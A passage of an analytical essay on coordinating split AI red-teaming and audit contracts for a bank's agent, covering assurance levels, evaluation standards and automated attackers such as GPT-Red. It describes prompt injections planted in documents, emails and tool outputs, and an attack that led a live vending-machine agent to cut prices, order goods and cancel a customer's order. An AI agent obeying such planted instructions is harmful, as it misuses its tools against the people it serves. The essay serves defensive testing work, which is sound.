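Brundage and colleagues propose something close to the international rule for group audits. Where one organisation lacks the necessary expertise, a lead auditor would hire or coordinate specialists and be responsible for the audit's scope, assessments, conclusions and report. If the developer has commissioned a separate security test, the lead auditor would still see the findings and would then check for gaps between traditional security risks, such as theft of trade secrets, and risks specific to AI,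 such as tampering with training data.

That last duty is unusually relevant to the bank, whose web firm and injection firm divide the work along almost the same line.

A lead auditor could lead in name only, while a subcontractor does all the real work. Brundage and colleagues recognise this and suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. A signature gives the lead auditor a good reason to read the subcontractors' work, but doesn't help if the lead auditor can't understand it.

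The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. The costs below are very uncertain estimates, and the last column describes the situation as Brundage and colleagues saw it in January 2026.

| Level | Typical length | Who does the work | Rough cost | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks | One organisation or a small team | $300,000–$600,000 | Possible already |
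| 2, moderate | Months or longer | Accredited evaluators, with a lead auditor for any subcontractors | $1 million or more | Expected by mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years, continuously | Several accredited auditors, with specialised subcontractors | Several million dollars a year | At least very difficult |
| 4, very high | Continuous | One or more lead auditors, subcontractors and probably a government | Several million dollars a year | Not feasible |

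The level depends mainly on how much the auditors can see. At level 1 they test one system, read a limited amount of internal material and take many of the company's statements on trust. At level 2 they repeat some of the company's own tests, interview staff in several departments and check that the system they examined is the one customers use. At level 3 they can investigate any area that worries them. At level 4 they assume that the company may be trying to deceive them.

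Level 1 would not fix split testing. Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit at that level risks several kinds of abstraction error, including mistaking one safe part for a safe whole. A lead auditor who coordinates specialists appears in their scheme only at level 2 and above. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The cost estimates are also for audits of those developers, so they don't show what it would cost to coordinate four small contracts at a bank.

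Illinois will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI, the auditing organisation that Brundage leads, endorsed the bill. A compliance audit checks whether a company follows its rules, so it will cover untested combinations only if those rules cover them.

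### What AI testing standards require

AEF-1 is a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations of AI, first published in 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators. According to Brundage and colleagues, it covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, limits on access and restrictions on publication. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped write the standard, says it applies these conditions by testing versions as close as possible to the product customers will use, disclosing which versions it received, and stating publicly if its access was insufficient. It also says it keeps control of its methods and conclusions.

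These are good rules for one evaluator, and honest disclosure of scope would make gaps easier to spot. But SecureBio's account doesn't cover how to combine findings from several evaluators. All four of the bank's firms could follow practices like SecureBio's and still leave the Swahili invoice untested.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls on frontier developers to give several expert organisations access across a range of risk areas. It also calls on them to allow and encourage evaluators to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff. This would reveal disagreements, but somebody would still have to look for untested combinations, because evaluators would have no conclusions about them to compare.

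AIUC-1 is a certification standard for agents, so it is closer to what the bank needs. It has over 50 safeguards in six domains, with quarterly third-party tests and annual certification, according to Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to the consortium behind the standard. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists separate requirements for outside tests of high-risk outputs, outputs beyond the agent's intended purpose, invented information and tool calls. A company could apparently use a different vendor to meet each one.

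Certification gives an auditor a better chance to see the whole agent. Sensiba, which offers these audits, begins by defining the agent to be assessed and reviewing the system's architecture, and one accredited auditor works with the client throughout. However, BSI, a certification company, says its part is to audit operational controls, such as governance and policies, in a scheme that also includes adversarial testing. The auditor who sees the whole agent may therefore not be the person who does the adversarial testing.

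Nobody yet knows how much a certificate is worth. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, writes that the standard is positioned as a "SOC 2 for AI agents" and thinks its value will depend on its structure, governance and market acceptance. If the comparison with SOC 2 holds, a buyer should also check what the certificate leaves to suppliers, starting with the developer of the underlying model.

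By contrast, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes one party, the model's developer, responsible for the model's risks. The code is voluntary, and developers can use its safety and security chapter to comply with some of their duties under the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute. Developers that sign must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Research. They must also describe external evaluations in their reports and clearly assign the roles of oversight, monitoring and assurance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code does not make the developer responsible for the risks of the agent that the bank builds on the model.

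The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for the science of AI evaluation, leaves red teaming and the evaluation of agents out of its scope. That may be sensible for a first document on evaluation practice, but it excludes most of the tests that would reveal the bank's gap.

None of these arrangements clearly requires anyone to compare the scopes of separate tests and try the combinations they leave out, though several would make the comparison easier. The fourth premise therefore seems too strong for a frontier developer, whose own staff can combine the results, but plausible for a bank that relies on four vendors and a certificate.

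### What the bank could do

The bank could name one of its own managers, one of the four firms or a fifth firm as lead assessor, without waiting for a regulator or paying for a million-dollar audit. It could then apply some combination of the measures below to that party.

| Measure | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A shared list of test factors | Surfaces and combinations missing from every contract | Any factor that nobody lists |
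| A budget reserved for crossed tests | Dangerous pairs, such as Swahili with documents | Failures that need three or more conditions |
| One end-to-end exercise | Minor findings that combine into a serious attack | Routes that the testers don't try |
| A published list of untested pairs | False confidence among readers of the reports | Nothing gets tested unless somebody acts on it |

The shared list should come before the contracts. The bank would list the entry points, languages, conversation lengths, permissions and attacker goals that matter to it, and each firm would mark which of these it will vary and which it will hold constant. The language firm would write "chat window only" and the injection firm would write "English only". A manager with no technical training could see from those two entries that nobody will test Swahili text in an invoice. This is probably the most useful of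 the four measures for the effort involved, since it needs only a spreadsheet and a meeting.

The list would also show which combinations aren't worth testing. If the agent can't send email, for example, there is little point in testing theft by email in ten languages. The bank should instead spend the money confirming that the agent can't send email.

A separate problem is that no contract pays the injection firm and the language firm to work together. The bank could solve this by reserving a tenth of its testing budget for crossed tests. Once the separate results arrive, it would spend that money on the combinations that look most worrying.

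With ten languages and five entry points, changing one factor at a time from an English chat window leaves 9 × 4 = 36 pairs of language and entry point untested. A small first pass could make ten attempts at each pair, or 360 in total. If attacks on a pair succeed 30% of the time, ten independent attempts have a 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, chance of producing at least one success. If attacks succeed 5% of the time, that chance is only about 40%. The first pass would therefore be a good way to find glaring weaknesses, but finding none would be weak evidence that a pair is secure. The bank could then make a hundred or more attempts at any pair that failed, and at pairs where even a rare success would do serious harm. To include conversation length and permissions, it could use a covering array to keep the number of tests manageable.

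The end-to-end exercise would borrow from the threat-led tests that regulators already require of some large banks. A small team would receive one goal, such as sending a customer's statements to an outside address, and could use any route through a realistic copy of the system. If none of the planted instructions worked on the model, the bank could help the team past that point, as in those tests. The exercise would probably expose the unrestricted tool that three firms' reports had described only in fragments. The team might never try Swahili, because it would have no reason to switch languages if it succeeded in English.

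Publishing the untested pairs would help customers and regulators who can't see the contracts, but it could also help attackers. The bank could reduce that risk by publishing a short summary, such as "instructions in documents tested in English only", and giving the full list to its regulator. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend giving full audit reports to the company's board, and in some cases its regulators, and summaries to everyone else. They also want each report to describe what was excluded and why, which would stop a vendor from leaving language out without comment.

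### Specialists, single assessors and independence

For some work, specialists surely find more in their own fields than an outsider would. A biologist will notice errors in a plan for making a virus that a penetration tester won't, and the 737 MAX panel itself criticised the FAA for having very few experts in how people and machines work together. This is a reason not to replace specialists with one generalist, which few people propose. The group auditor, the lead AI auditor and the bank's manager with a spreadsheet all leave the specialists in place. The main drawback is that coordination takes time and money from testing, so a bank with a small budget should start with the list.

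A more serious worry is that a lead assessor has blind spots. If it omits language from the shared list, all four vendors may assume the omission was deliberate. Firms working without coordination might by luck have chosen different factors. Brundage and colleagues want a broad pool of auditors partly to avoid a single point of failure, and at their highest assurance level several teams would check the same company independently. A cheaper precaution would be to let each of the bank's firms spend part of its time testing factors outside the shared list.

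The lead assessor also needs permission to look beyond the original scope. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should be able to adjust the scope as problems emerge. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside a developer, discusses logging evaluators' activity to catch "scope creep", meaning access to systems or information beyond the agreed review. Both concerns are reasonable, but they conflict, since a combination that nobody foresaw will often lie outside the agreed review. A contract could settle this by naming someone who can approve an extension within a day or two.

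A lead assessor who controls the overall conclusion would also face more pressure to report favourably than four testers who each control a part. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1 because its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argues that the standard can't stop a developer from rewarding favourable evaluations with future access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to handle accreditation and funding, which would make testers' income less dependent on the client's approval. That would improve independence but wouldn't by itself make anyone test a new combination.

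### Sharing results without sharing secrets

Vendors may have good reasons not to share. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect, and that current methods protect evaluators' secrets especially poorly. If a developer sees the test questions, it can train a model to pass them. SecureBio therefore keeps some of its tasks completely private and gives developers summary scores that don't reveal performance on individual tasks.

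At the bank, the injection firm's collection of attacks is its main commercial asset, so it won't want to share them with the language firm. But most of the coordination doesn't require sharing them. The shared list needs only the names of factors, and the list of untested pairs follows from it. A lead assessor can compare findings without knowing the exact wording of every attack.

The crossed test is harder because somebody has to translate the attacks. The bank could have a translator from the language firm work on the injection firm's computers under a confidentiality agreement, or the injection firm could hire its own translator. Brundage and colleagues describe stricter arrangements used in other industries, such as "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. They also mention secure evaluation hardware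 that protects both sides' information, though tests of it with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute involved only small systems not in commercial use. A translator with a signed agreement should be enough for invoices in Swahili.

### Automated red teaming

Automation may make the argument about budgets out of date. In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. In training, GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a failure, such as a successful prompt injection, and the models it attacks earn a reward for resisting and finishing their original tasks. As these models improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks. Each training scenario defines what counts as success and what GPT-Red controls, such as part of a file, the body of an email or the output of a tool.

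In scenarios that were not part of its training, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red teamers, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts each side made or what they cost, so we can't compare the cost per successful attack. But a model can keep testing combinations of language and document type at any hour, which most human testers would find tedious.

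GPT-Red can also run something like an end-to-end exercise. OpenAI had it attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red developed its attacks in a simulation and then used them on the live agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, and the model now fails against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. He and colleagues had far more success against GPT-5.6 Sol with a different kind of attack, their simulated frauds. Training against an automated attacker can therefore make a model very resistant to the attacks that attacker explores without making it safe against others.

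This limits how far automation can replace coordination. OpenAI's post on GPT-Red gives no breakdown by language. An automated tester that rewords an attack thousands of times may still write every version in English if its instructions and scenarios are in English. It might start translating attacks on its own, but the bank would have to check. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red only internally and plans to continue testing with people and outside firms. The bank may be able to buy a similar service, since specialist firms also supply automated attackers, such as Gray Swan's Shade, which Anthropic used.

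If it can, the 360 attempts in its first pass would become a minor expense. Someone would still need to put Swahili on the list, connect the tester to a realistic copy of the agent and decide what to do about a successful attack. Someone who reads Swahili may also need to check whether a reply was a refusal, a misunderstanding or the first step of a theft, because AI judges often disagreed with human annotators in the government institutes' joint exercise.
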